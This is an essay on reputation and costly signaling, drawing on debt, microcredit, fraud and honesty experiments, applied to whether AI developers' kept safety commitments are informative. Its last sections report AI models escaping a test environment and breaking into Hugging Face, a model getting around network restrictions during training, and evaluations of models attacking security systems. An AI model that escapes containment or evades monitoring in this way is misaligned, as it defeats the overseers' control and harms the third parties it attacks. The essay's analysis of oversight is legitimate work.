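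If there were no risky borrowers, the chooser would owe $110 from the start and would take the safe project on his first loan. If more than about 42 percent of borrowers were risky, lenders would have to charge more than the $120 a safe project pays, and nobody could borrow. A less patient chooser, with a δ below 0.83, would gamble on every loan.

This seems to contradict the theorem of Cripps and colleagues, in which a secure reputation encourages an opportunist to slack. But one engine failure barely affects a trusted garage, whereas a safe borrower in Diamond's model never defaults, so a single default ruins even the best record. (Diamond adds that lenders needn't cut off credit completely. If even risky projects were profitable enough to finance, a default would raise the interest rate instead, with a similar effect.)

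In the argument about AI developers, a clean record is evidence of type, but in Diamond's model a record can also change what an opportunist does. If customers, investors and recruits reward a developer for its record, *V* rises and premise 4 becomes harder to satisfy. Lenders have good reason to reward repayment, because every round of loans removes some of the gamblers. But if premise 2 is right, safety promises that are easy to keep screen out hardly anyone, so a careful observer has no such reason to reward a developer for keeping them. A developer's record would then restrain it only if people overvalued the record. The loans in Diamond's model also never grow, whereas the stake at a pause threshold may grow faster than the value of being trusted.

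### Defaulters who can do without lenders

Losing access to credit is a weak punishment for a borrower who no longer needs it. Bulow and Rogoff (1989) made this point about governments in *Sovereign Debt*, arguing that under fairly general conditions, a small country's reputation for repayment can't sustain lending to it, so creditors must be able to impose direct sanctions.

An example adapted from a model in Cole and Kehoe (1997), *Models of Sovereign Debt*, shows why. Every other year a country needs $1 billion for a project that pays $1.5 billion a year later. The interest rate is 10 percent, and the country discounts future money at the same rate. It borrows the $1 billion, repays $1.1 billion, and keeps $400 million.

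If a country could neither borrow nor save after defaulting, it would gain $1.1 billion by defaulting but lose the $400 million profit from every later project. Those profits are worth $1.9 billion today, so it would repay. But suppose it can still deposit money abroad. It defaults, puts $909 million of the unpaid $1.1 billion in a foreign bank, and has $1 billion a year later to finance the next project itself. If it repeats this after every project, it will be $191 million better off each time than if it had kept borrowing and repaying. Lenders who foresee the default won't make the original loan.

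Cole and Kehoe accept that a government that defaults can still save, and they call the bankers who would take its deposits "Swiss bankers". But they think direct sanctions poorly explain why governments repay, because there is little evidence that creditors used sanctions to enforce debts in the twentieth century. They propose instead that governments repay because a default can damage their other relationships.

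Suppose the country also hosts foreign oil companies. They produce $1.5 billion of oil a year, for which the government promises to pay them $1.2 billion, leaving it $300 million. If the companies would leave after a default on the bank debt, a government that defaulted would have no reason to pay them either. Breaking both promises would gain it $2.3 billion at once, but the lost oil income is worth $3 billion, so it keeps both.

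A second group of bankers on the same terms would not help, because defaulting on both groups would double the government's gain as well as its loss. The other relationship has to be worth more to the government than what it could seize by betraying everyone at once.

The oil companies must also see the default as a sign that the government would cheat *them*. In Cole and Kehoe's model they do, because they believe an honest government would never break either contract. If investors thought, for example, that governments commonly cheated banks but treated oil companies fairly, a default might barely change how the oil companies expected to be treated.

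Cole and Kehoe's example is Peru. When Alan García became president in 1985, he limited foreign debt payments to 10 percent of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies. Capital flight accelerated, and in 1987 he proposed nationalising banks and insurers. Cole and Kehoe think his early actions had damaged trust that he would respect property in general. The case is suggestive, but it can't show what limiting debt payments alone would have done, because García had also revoked the oil contracts.

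Peru also shows how a borrower's type can change with its leader. *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2021) models a government whose hidden type switches back and forth between committed and opportunistic. An opportunistic government borrows just as a committed one would, so lenders learn its type only when it defaults.

For an AI developer, the equivalent of the foreign deposit is revenue from the model it promised to withhold. If that revenue lets it fund its next model without outside investors, it can break the promise and survive losing their trust. It may still keep the promise to protect its other relationships. A hospital that relies on the developer to keep patient records private may leave if it takes the broken pause promise as a warning about its own contract. *V* should therefore include every relationship that would suffer, but only to the extent that the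 people in it would take the broken promise as a warning about their own dealings with the developer.

### Loans that grow with repayment

Every loan in Diamond's model is the same size, but many lenders reward repayment with a larger loan, a practice economists call *progressive lending*. VoxDev's *Microfinance Issue2 Event Slideshow* (2024) lists it as a standard feature of classic microcredit, which provides small loans to poor borrowers.

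The prospect of a larger loan gives a borrower more to lose by defaulting on the current one. It can also distort how he uses the money. *Progressive Lending as an Enforcement Mechanism in Microfinance Programs* (2004) shows that a borrower may have to split his project into parts and do the less productive ones first, so that he still has a reason to repay.

The prospect of future credit seems to encourage repayment. CEPR's *Microfinance Issue 2*, a review of the evidence, reports that repayment improves when lenders make future loans conditional on it. The review also finds that lenders can get high repayment rates without group liability. But lenders can make future loans conditional on repayment without making each loan larger than the last, so this evidence doesn't show that increasing loan sizes helps.

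Carlson (2018), in *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets*, studied loan size using data from a digital lender in Africa. The lender's rules set loan sizes in steps, so it offered otherwise similar people different amounts. New borrowers who received a larger first loan were more likely to default. A closely related paper, *How Borrowers Respond to Dynamic Incentives?*, confirms this finding for first-time borrowers but reports that repeat borrowers who received larger increases responded differently.

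The result for new borrowers fits the idea that a larger stake tempts more opportunists, but the second paper also gives another reason for it. Larger loans are harder to repay, so a borrower who wants to keep his promise may be unable to.

Cecchi, Koster and Lensink (2021), in *Liquidity defaults and progressive lending in microfinance*, examined that danger. They invited 271 members of a microfinance institution in Coroico, Bolivia, to play an experimental borrowing game, and modelled how people decide what they can afford. In the model, borrowers treat the lender's limit as a guide to what they can repay. If the limit rises faster than their income, they borrow too much and default without intending to. Each increase after a repayment can add to their misplaced confidence.

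*Asset-based microfinance for microenterprises* (Bari, Malik and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment in Pakistan that tried a much larger step with microcredit clients who had already completed their earlier loans. One group was offered a business asset worth four times the usual borrowing limit, and a control group an interest-free loan at the usual limit. Clients in the first group went on to run larger businesses with higher profits, and their households spent more, particularly on food and children's education. The gains were large and persistent, so good borrowers can miss out on a lot when lenders raise their credit only in small steps.

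The first group's contracts were hire-purchase agreements, in which the client uses the asset while paying for it in instalments and owns it only at the end. A client who stopped paying could lose the machine. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a good record alone would justify lending four times as much in cash.

### Bust-out fraud

A credit card lets the borrower get cash or goods that the lender can't easily recover. In a *bust-out*, someone opens an account, makes small purchases and pays every bill on time. The lender raises the limit, perhaps several times. The borrower then uses all the available credit within a few days and stops paying.

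Suppose a card starts with a limit of $500 that doubles every six months. After two years of small, punctual payments, the limit is $8,000. A fraudster has given up almost nothing by making those payments, since the bills were for things he wanted anyway, and an honest customer would have the same record. The limit grows about 12 percent a month, which by Watson's waiting rule is just fast enough that a thief like the bookkeeper does better to wait than to steal early.

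Some people who default this way may not have planned it from the start. An opportunistic shopkeeper, for example, might be able to use up to $500 of credit productively and make a $100 profit on it each period. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, honest borrowing is worth $1,000 to him, which is $100 this period plus $900 in future profits. He will keep paying as long as his limit is no more than $1,000. If the lender rewards ten years of punctual payments by raising the limit to $5,000, taking the money becomes worth five times as much as staying honest.

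His record hasn't raised the highest safe limit, which depends on what his shop can earn with the credit. Here, unlike in Diamond's model, the reward for a good record increases the temptation more than it increases *V*.

Bust-outs are hard to count because lenders can't easily tell what a borrower intended. Someone who has just lost his job may also borrow up to the limit on every card and then stop paying. Any estimate of losses from bust-outs therefore depends on how the lender separates fraud from hardship.

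### Which defences need a good reputation

Collateral reduces the gain from default even for a borrower who doesn't care about future credit. If he borrows $1,000 against a machine worth $700 both to him and on resale, he gains only $300 by defaulting. The protection weakens if the machine loses value or he can hide it.

Collateral also affects what lenders can learn from a repayment. Ordoñez, Perez-Reyna and Yogo (2015), in *Debt*, model good borrowers who have extra income that lenders can't see. These borrowers can prove themselves by taking on debt and paying it down from that income, while bad borrowers have to repay old loans with new ones. If the collateral's value swings widely, the debt needed to tell the two types apart becomes too expensive, and lenders learn less.

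Covenants depend partly on reputation. A covenant is a condition in the loan contract, such as a ban on certain investments. If the borrower breaks it, the lender can demand early repayment. Someone has to watch for breaches, and in Diamond (1991), *Monitoring and Reputation*, banks do so at a cost.

In the example of the chooser with a $100 loan, suppose the bank has a one-in-five chance of catching a gamble in time to stop the loan, and ignore the bank's costs. The chooser then needs a *V* of only $26, instead of $60, to prefer the safe project on his first loan. His future credit would be worth $32 even if he never gambled again, so he is careful from the start.

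Diamond finds that monitoring improves conduct most among borrowers with middling credit ratings. The best-rated borrowers have so much to lose by defaulting that they behave well without monitoring. The worst-rated have little to lose even if the bank catches them, so monitoring only helps the bank turn some of them away. When interest rates are high or future profits look poor, a good reputation is worth less, and some higher-rated borrowers need monitoring too. Covenants are little use against a bust-out, because the borrower can spend the money before anyone enforces them.

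Shared credit files rely entirely on reputation. According to Ordoñez and colleagues, repayment history is the most important of the five factors in the FICO score, a leading measure of creditworthiness for American consumers. When lenders share that history, one default damages the borrower's standing with every lender, which is the kind of spillover that Cole and Kehoe describe. Sharing also lets each lender see when a borrower has five $8,000 cards rather than one.

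But a shared credit file can also help a fraudster, since paying one lender on time makes the others more willing to raise his limits. The prospect of a ruined file deters him from defaulting on all of them at once only if he expects to need credit again under the same name. Weighting repayments by value would help, as it does with sellers' ratings.

Limits on credit growth protect a lender even when it has misjudged the borrower, because he can't draw more than the limit. They can also keep a borrower honest when concern for his reputation wouldn't be enough by itself. A $1,000 limit would have done this for the shopkeeper, even if the lender never learned his type. In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (1988), a ceiling on lending plays a similar role for governments that might repudiate their debts. The ceiling is more likely to restrict borrowing when the government is impatient or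 earns little from its investments. It can also prevent worthwhile investment, as a strict limit would have done for the clients in Pakistan.

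## What a kept or broken small promise reveals

The shopkeeper with the $500 limit would have paid whether or not he was honest, so his lender learned nothing about his honesty from the payment. Yet a lender who raises a borrower's limit after each punctual payment treats the payment as a sign of honesty. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out how burdensome an action must be before an observer can learn from it. Its subject is job applicants, who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for describing themselves accurately. A developer that reaches a pause threshold once in several years has much the same difficulty building a reputation.

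### When an action separates the types

In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and an employer can't tell them apart before hiring them. The employer can see their education, which here teaches nothing useful. Reaching level *y* costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive one only *y*/2, perhaps because she finds studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a required level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement is worth 1 in extra pay. The less productive worker doesn't bother if *y*\* is above 1, and the more productive one does if *y*\*/2 is below 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. (A requirement of 1.9 sorts them no better than one of 1.1. It only makes the good workers spend more.)

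A kept promise separates a committed developer from an opportunist only if keeping it would cost the opportunist more than it would gain from being believed, while the committed developer would still keep it. Withholding a model loses the same sales whatever the developer's motives, so the two types must differ in something other than money. That difference can be psychological, since Spence includes psychological costs among the costs of signaling. Suppose that withholding a model costs $5 billion in profit and that being believed afterwards is worth $3 billion. An opportunist releases the model because withholding it would lose more than it gains. A developer that would pay $4 billion to avoid breaking its word withholds the model, because its net cost is $1 billion, which is less than the $3 billion gain.

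In this example, a promise distinguishes the two developers only if keeping it costs between $3 billion and $7 billion. Both would keep it at $1 billion, and neither would at $8 billion, because even the second developer isn't perfectly committed, and perhaps no real one is. Spence makes a similar point about education. If it is available only in large units, there may be no level that productive workers would choose and others wouldn't.

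Spence also found equilibria in which everyone pays for a signal that reveals nothing. If half the workers are of each kind, an employer might pay 1.5 to anyone with an education level of 0.4 and only 1 to anyone without it. Both kinds of worker then get the education, since it costs them at most 0.4 and raises their pay by 0.5. The employer learns nothing but has no reason to drop the requirement. Publishing safety frameworks could persist in the same way, because any developer that didn't publish one would look bad. Spence adds that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. A safety report that also wins corporate customers may stop working as a signal for the same reason.

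### Ten cheap promises and one costly one

Bayes' rule turns this into numbers. Start with a prior of 0.30 that a developer is committed, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Assume that committed types always keep their promises, and that an opportunist keeps each cheap promise with probability 0.95, independently of the others. After ten kept promises,

new odds = 0.43 × (1 / 0.95)¹⁰ = 0.72,

which is a reputation of about 0.42. Now replace the ten cheap promises with a single costly one that an opportunist would keep with probability 0.20:

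new odds = 0.43 × (1 / 0.20) = 2.14.

That is a reputation of about 0.68. It would take 31 cheap promises to do as much.

A developer could keep thirty-one small promises in a few years, though. On these assumptions, keeping a hundred would raise its reputation to 0.99, and premise 3 would be badly wrong. This result depends on the word "independently", which implies that opportunists break small promises more or less at random and so eventually slip. That doesn't describe an opportunist that keeps small promises on purpose because the record is useful.

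The table compares three populations of opportunists. In all of them, opportunists keep 95 percent of cheap promises on average.

| Cheap promises kept | Every opportunist breaks 1 in 20, at random | Half never break one, half break 1 in 10 | One opportunist in 20 breaks them all, the rest none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

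The assumptions give the same answer after one promise but very different answers after a hundred. A clean record can rule out only the opportunists who sometimes slip. If half of all opportunists never slip, the likelihood ratio can't rise above two, however long the record. If no opportunist ever slips, the ratio stays at one and the reputation stays at 0.30.

So independence is the assumption to test, and a clean record can't test it. A firm with 40 kept promises might be committed or might be careful. A better test is to look at promises that nobody was likely to check. A firm that keeps its word only for the sake of its record has little reason to bother with those, so a deliberate keeper should lapse more often out of sight. It also helps to ask how many decisions the record contains. A hundred reports that one department files under one law are closer to a single decision to comply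 than to a hundred separate ones. (An opportunist that prefers to betray early, as some do in Watson's models, would make even a small promise informative.)

The 0.20 for the costly promise is also a guess, because outsiders seldom know what a firm gave up. Suppose an observer thinks the promise was equally likely to have been costly or cheap, and that an opportunist would keep a costly promise with probability 0.20 and a cheap one with probability 0.95. The opportunist's average probability of keeping the promise is then 0.575, and a kept promise raises the observer's probability that the firm is not an opportunist from 0.30 to only 0.43. That gain is about two-thirds smaller than it would be if the observer knew the promise was costly. A developer that wants credit for a sacrifice therefore has good reason to let outsiders see its accounts.

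### What one lapse is worth

Even committed firms miss deadlines. Suppose they break 2 percent of their small promises and opportunists break 5 percent. A kept promise then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and raises a 0.30 probability that the firm is committed to only 0.307. A broken promise has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, and lowers the probability from 0.30 to about 0.15. The firm would then have to keep 30 promises to return to 0.30.

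A broken small promise changes an observer's opinion of the firm much more than a kept one because lapses are rare. If she uses Bayes' rule, her possible revisions must cancel out on average. Here she expects a lapse only 4 percent of the time, so a large fall after a lapse balances a tiny rise after a kept promise. With the costly promise, the two outcomes are closer to equally likely, and both are informative. Keeping it raises her estimate of the probability that the firm is committed from 0.30 to 0.68, and breaking it lowers that estimate to zero if committed types never break a costly promise.

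Carelessness can make a broken promise much less informative. Suppose that both types accidentally break 2 percent of their promises, and that opportunists break another 3 percent on purpose. If the observer can establish that a lapse was an accident, the likelihood ratio is one and the reputation stays at 0.30. If she can establish that it was deliberate, the reputation falls to zero. If she can't tell, it falls to 0.15. Checking whether the lapse helped the firm can help her tell, since honest mistakes are no more likely when they benefit the firm. A report that is three days late for no apparent gain is probably an accident, but the delay is more suspicious if it means the report appears three days after a product launch.

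A lapse could even be evidence that a firm is committed. An opportunist whose record is its main asset may take more care over deadlines than a committed firm that feels it has nothing to prove. If opportunists lapse 1 percent of the time and committed firms 2 percent, a lapse raises the probability that a firm is committed from 0.30 to 0.46. Too little is known about these rates to justify trusting a firm more for being late, but the example shows that a lapse counts against a firm only if committed firms lapse less often than opportunists.

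### Wallets with more money in them

All of this assumes that temptation governs what opportunists do and that opportunists are common. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment whose result most people failed to predict. Research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, museums, post offices, hotels, police stations and similar institutions in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each time, the assistant told an employee at the counter that he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a grocery list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also contained the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers then counted how many employees wrote to the owner within 100 days.

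Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with it. Money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries and did not significantly lower it in any. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tried wallets containing $94.15, the rates were 46 percent with no money, 61 percent with $13.45 and 72 percent with $94.15.

Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain this, because security cameras, bystanders and American states' lost-property laws made no meaningful difference to the pattern. Employees didn't keep the cash from the wallets they returned, either. The researchers collected a sample and found more than 98 percent of the money. They attribute the result partly to concern for the owner, since employees were 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key, which is valuable only to its owner, and partly to what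 they call theft aversion. People they surveyed said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held. For many people, this discomfort grows faster than the gain from keeping the wallet as the amount of money rises.

When 299 members of the public forecast the American results, they wrongly predicted, on average, that reporting would fall from 73 percent with no money to 55 percent with $94.15. A group of 279 leading academic economists expected rates of 69, 69 and 66 percent as the amount rose. These forecasts are a reason not to accept premise 5 just because it seems obvious.

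The wallet experiment also shows that many people who fail a small test would pass a larger one. Because the researchers assigned the money at random, the rise in reporting from 46 percent for empty wallets to 72 percent for full ones means that at least 26 in every 100 employees would have ignored an empty wallet but reported a full one. These 26, nearly half of the 54 who ignored an empty wallet, presumably did so because writing an email is a nuisance.

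This is weak evidence about AI companies. The employees had promised nothing, the most they could gain was $94, and many worked behind counters where looking after lost property is arguably part of the job. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, adds that the person handing in the wallet had visibly chosen not to keep it, which may have prompted the employee to be honest too. Theft aversion also restrains only people who see the act as theft. A board that releases a model after a disputed test result can tell itself that the threshold was never crossed and that it owes its shareholders the revenue.

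### Splitting and stealing on television

Much larger sums were at stake on *Golden Balls*, a British game show that ran from 2007 to 2009. In the final, two contestants each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. In *Split or Steal?* (2012), Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler analysed the choices of 574 finalists in 287 episodes. The average jackpot was £13,416, the median was £4,300 and the largest was £100,150. Luck largely determined the size, so the comparison between large and small jackpots is fairly free of confounding factors.

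Overall, 53 percent of finalists split. For jackpots of up to £500 the figure was 73 percent, and for large ones it was about 45 percent. This is the pattern that the models lead one to expect, except that the decline stopped. Above about £1,500, van den Assem and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the rate was flat. Some contestants apparently had a price below £1,500, while many others had none that the show could reach. (Splitting also costs nothing if the other player steals, so a contestant who expected the worst could look generous for free.)

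These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a small test reveals. If everyone who would split a large jackpot would also split a small one, then of every 73 people who split a small jackpot, 45 would also split a large one. That is 62 percent, compared with 45 percent of all finalists, and the likelihood ratio is about two. The wallet results suggest that this assumption may be false. Finalists also had no larger jackpot ahead of them, so they had no reason to split a small one in order to steal later. An AI developer may have such a reason, which would push the ratio towards one.

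A few hundred pounds is a lot of money by the standards of most experiments, but the contestants seem to have treated it as trivial because they might have been playing for tens of thousands. Van den Assem and colleagues call this "big peanuts". In the earliest episodes, before contestants had seen much of the show, doubling the largest jackpot they could have won made them about 12 percentage points more likely to split the one they ended up playing for. An observer judging whether a promise was costly should therefore compare the cost with the sums the firm is used to, since forgoing $100 million may be trivial for a company worth a trillion dollars.

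Just over half the finalists on the show explicitly promised to split, and those who did were 31 percentage points more likely to split than those who did not. Nothing enforced the promise, so under the models it should carry no information, yet it predicted conduct better than anything else in the data. In *Malleable Lies*, which also uses data from a high-stakes game show, contestants whose statements were conditional or only implied were less likely to cooperate. This fits the paper's premise that people who dislike lying but intend to steal will choose statements they can later defend as true. A pause commitment full of conditions may deserve the same suspicion, although a developer can also have honest reasons for conditions.

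Finalists who had told small lies in the earlier rounds, by contrast, were no more likely than the others to steal at the end. Contestants in those rounds often lied about the balls they were hiding, and after each vote all the players revealed what their hidden balls contained. Of the finalists, 41 percent had lied in the first round and 36 percent in the second. Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that players regarded these lies as part of the game, like bluffing in poker.

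### Larger stakes in villages and laboratories

Leibbrandt, Maitra and Neelim (2017), in *Large Stakes and Little Honesty?*, raised the stakes a hundredfold in an experiment in villages near Dhaka, Bangladesh. A sender knew how two options would divide a sum of money and told a receiver in another village which one would earn the receiver more. The receiver then chose an option without ever learning whether the message was true. The two players divided 100 taka, a good day's income, in the low-stakes version and 10,000 taka, about six months' income, in the high-stakes version, where a successful lie could earn the sender up to 5,000 taka more than the truth.

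The share of senders who told the truth fell from 66 percent of 91 in the lower-stakes games to 47 percent of 30 in the high-stakes ones. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of stakes, because some of the lower-stakes games offered a smaller proportional reward for lying. With matching divisions, honesty fell by 20 percentage points in one case and 13 in the other, and neither drop is statistically reliable with so few senders. Still, the direction supports premise 5, as does the decline on *Golden Balls*. It is at least as striking that almost half the high-stakes senders told the truth when lying could have brought them months of income and no one would have found out.

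In some of the games with lower stakes, senders could choose to say nothing. Nearly a fifth did, which reduced the share of true messages but not of false ones. Apparently, many people who had told the truth did so to avoid lying, not because they particularly wanted to inform anyone. The same may be true of a developer with no false statements on its record, so it matters what the developer was obliged to disclose.

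Experiments give conflicting results on how stakes affect trust and cooperation. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. Johansson-Stenman, Martinsson and Mahmud (2005), in *Does Stake Size Matter in Trust Games*, found that people in rural Bangladesh sent a smaller share as the stakes grew, though most players in both roles still sent substantial fractions at very large stakes. In *Trust building among strangers*, most participants kept the entire gain, but people became more trusting and more trustworthy as the stakes rose. *Does stake size matter for cooperation and punishment?* (2008) found no significant effect of stakes in a game where players contribute to a common pool.

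Someone who stays honest when lying would benefit them and nobody would find out is not an opportunist, at least at that stake. These experiments are therefore mainly evidence about the prior. They suggest that many people would keep a promise that an opportunist in the models would break, so a prior of 0.30 looks low for a person chosen at random. It may not be low for a company, because competition and investors help decide who runs it.

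The experiments give less reason to think observers weigh a record properly. *Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game*, which pools 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants, found that the rate at which a partner returned trust had by far the largest influence on how much people learned to trust that partner. That rate is a sensible guide when every round puts the same amount at risk, but it would give a perfect score to a developer that has filed forty reports on time and never had to decide whether to pause.

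## Which kept AI safety commitments were costly enough to be informative

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each faced the choice of whether to hold back models they could have sold. Outsiders can learn about a developer's type from such a decision if they know whether the developer had promised to hold the model back, what it gave up by doing so, whether an opportunist would have done the same, and whether anyone outside the company checked.

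A developer that delays a risky model without having promised to may well be careful, but it hasn't shown that it keeps its word.

### How a promise can cost something

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, sorts the costs that make promises believable into four kinds. Two of them, installment and reducible costs, were added to the existing theory of how states signal their intentions by Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020).

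| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks its word | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever happens later | Building test facilities |
| Installment cost | Later, as it keeps the commitment going | Continuous checks on AI systems |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but it may earn the money back | Making models easier to interpret |

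Tying hands can make an opportunist keep its promises without revealing that it is an opportunist. Suppose a developer would gain $5 billion by releasing a model but lose $4 billion in future trust. An opportunist would release it. If breaking a public promise not to release the model would cost another $2 billion, even an opportunist would hold it back. The public is safer, but it can't tell from this whether the developer is an opportunist. The other three kinds of cost can separate the types, provided they exceed what the resulting trust is worth to an opportunist.

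In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made a signal more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. People may therefore discount many low-cost signals without being told to, which is more encouraging than the trust-game results.

CSET's example of an installment cost in the AI industry is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude chatbot until another company had released something similar. Anthropic lost an early lead that it could not recover. But it had made no public promise to wait, so the delay was evidence of caution more than of reliability. (Helen Toner, one of the report's authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.)

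### Scorecards for cheap promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety research, security and privacy. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored them on 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company got a point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, while the average for the 16 companies was a little over half. They did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, with 11 companies scoring zero.

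A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. A company may protect its weights well but say little about how, because the details would help a thief. By contrast, almost any developer would meet the indicator for advancing AI safety research, since customers want reliable models too.

The low average still fits poorly with premise 2. If keeping small promises benefits every developer, nearly all of them should have kept these and said so. One explanation is that few people were checking, so an opportunistic developer had little reason to keep the promises or report that it had. If so, a developer that documented its compliance before anyone started scoring it would deserve slightly more credit than premise 3 allows. But company size could also explain some of the differences, because a large developer has more staff to write the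 documents.

IBM and Mistral signed the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, but neither was among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR counted in December 2025.

Other scorecards grade the quality of companies' safety plans, not whether the companies followed them. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025, Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to control extremely capable AI. A developer can comply perfectly with a weak framework, so plan quality and compliance need separate scores.

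### Safeguards that let a release go ahead

The safeguards Anthropic introduced in May 2025 cost it more than publishing a report would have. Its policy at the time required a set of protections, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, so it released the model with the protections as a precaution. They included filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's weights.

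In this case Anthropic had made a clear promise beforehand, and it acted before it was sure the promise applied. The filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests, which makes them an installment cost. But Anthropic released the model, and an opportunist might also pay for filters to avoid blame for a weapons attack. Outsiders could test the filters by trying to get past them, but they couldn't test the security in the same way. About a week earlier, Anthropic had also made the promise easier to keep by narrowing the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

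OpenAI made similar preparations in June 2025, including more testing and extra security, as its models approached its "High" threshold for biology. In a later post, OpenAI cited these steps as a precedent for its handling of cyber risks.

Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, and these organisations could use it to repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. A general release would have brought in more customers. But Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, so it's hard to name a promise that required the restriction. A developer short of computing power might also start with a few large customers for commercial reasons, and would gain publicity from a model considered too dangerous for general release.

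Restricted access has since become common. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both companies were releasing models to chosen partners first. OpenAI later restricted its models' help with cybersecurity, and it admits that GPT-6.2 is less useful than its predecessor even for permitted security tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). This is a real sacrifice, but it affects only one of the many uses for which OpenAI sells the model.

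### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

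In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to halt development at the "Critical" level. On 7 August, it decided that Astra, the model it was about to release, might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

However, OpenAI may not have paused because of this promise. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) connects the two-week pause with the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra took no part. Neither post gives dates for the pause, so readers can't tell whether it began before or after the warning about Astra. Some Astra training continued after that warning, under stricter controls. The framework may allow this, because its instruction to halt applies only until OpenAI has *specified* the standards. It also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI judges whether they do.

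The order of later events doesn't make this case more informative. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and released it on 3 September, the date of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). By the time the company made the rating official, it had already decided its new safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI has to keep supplying that computing power for as long as the monitoring continues, and doing so is probably easier than faking it.

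Even a developer that cared only about money might pause after a security breach. Suppose a two-week pause costs $1 billion, and a second breach would cost $10 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. If repairing its security during the pause cuts the chance of a second breach from 20 percent to 5 percent, the developer avoids $1.5 billion in losses on average, which is more than the pause costs.

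OpenAI had other selfish reasons to stop. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to go public, and investors would have asked about a second breach. In July, members of Congress had introduced a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their models, and by the end of September Reuters had reported a Federal Trade Commission investigation of the large AI developers.

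The best argument that the pause was informative is that OpenAI paused alone. Four days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, so OpenAI couldn't expect its main rival to lose the same two weeks. Toner, who had left OpenAI's board by then, called the pause a positive sign.

Outsiders checked the model's test results more than the pause itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model, includes alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best did what people wanted. In a test designed to draw models into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. But the institute found that Astra was more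 likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two tests put models in different situations, so both results can be right. The institute's finding still makes it harder to accept OpenAI's word that the delay lasted long enough.

### Eleven days in September

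The new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September, a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint.

OpenAI seems to have broken a small promise here. In August, it said that after a top-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If the September alert was top-priority, staff stopped the run about two hours late, although they may have contained the model before then. OpenAI had little to gain from the delay, so it looks more like a slow response than bad faith. It still shows that a developer can fail to stop on time even when its own rules are clear.

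OpenAI then stopped training, evaluations and all use of tools by its most capable models. On 1 September it had written that safety required "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient". That promise is vague, but this pause was a clearer case of keeping a promise than the August pause.

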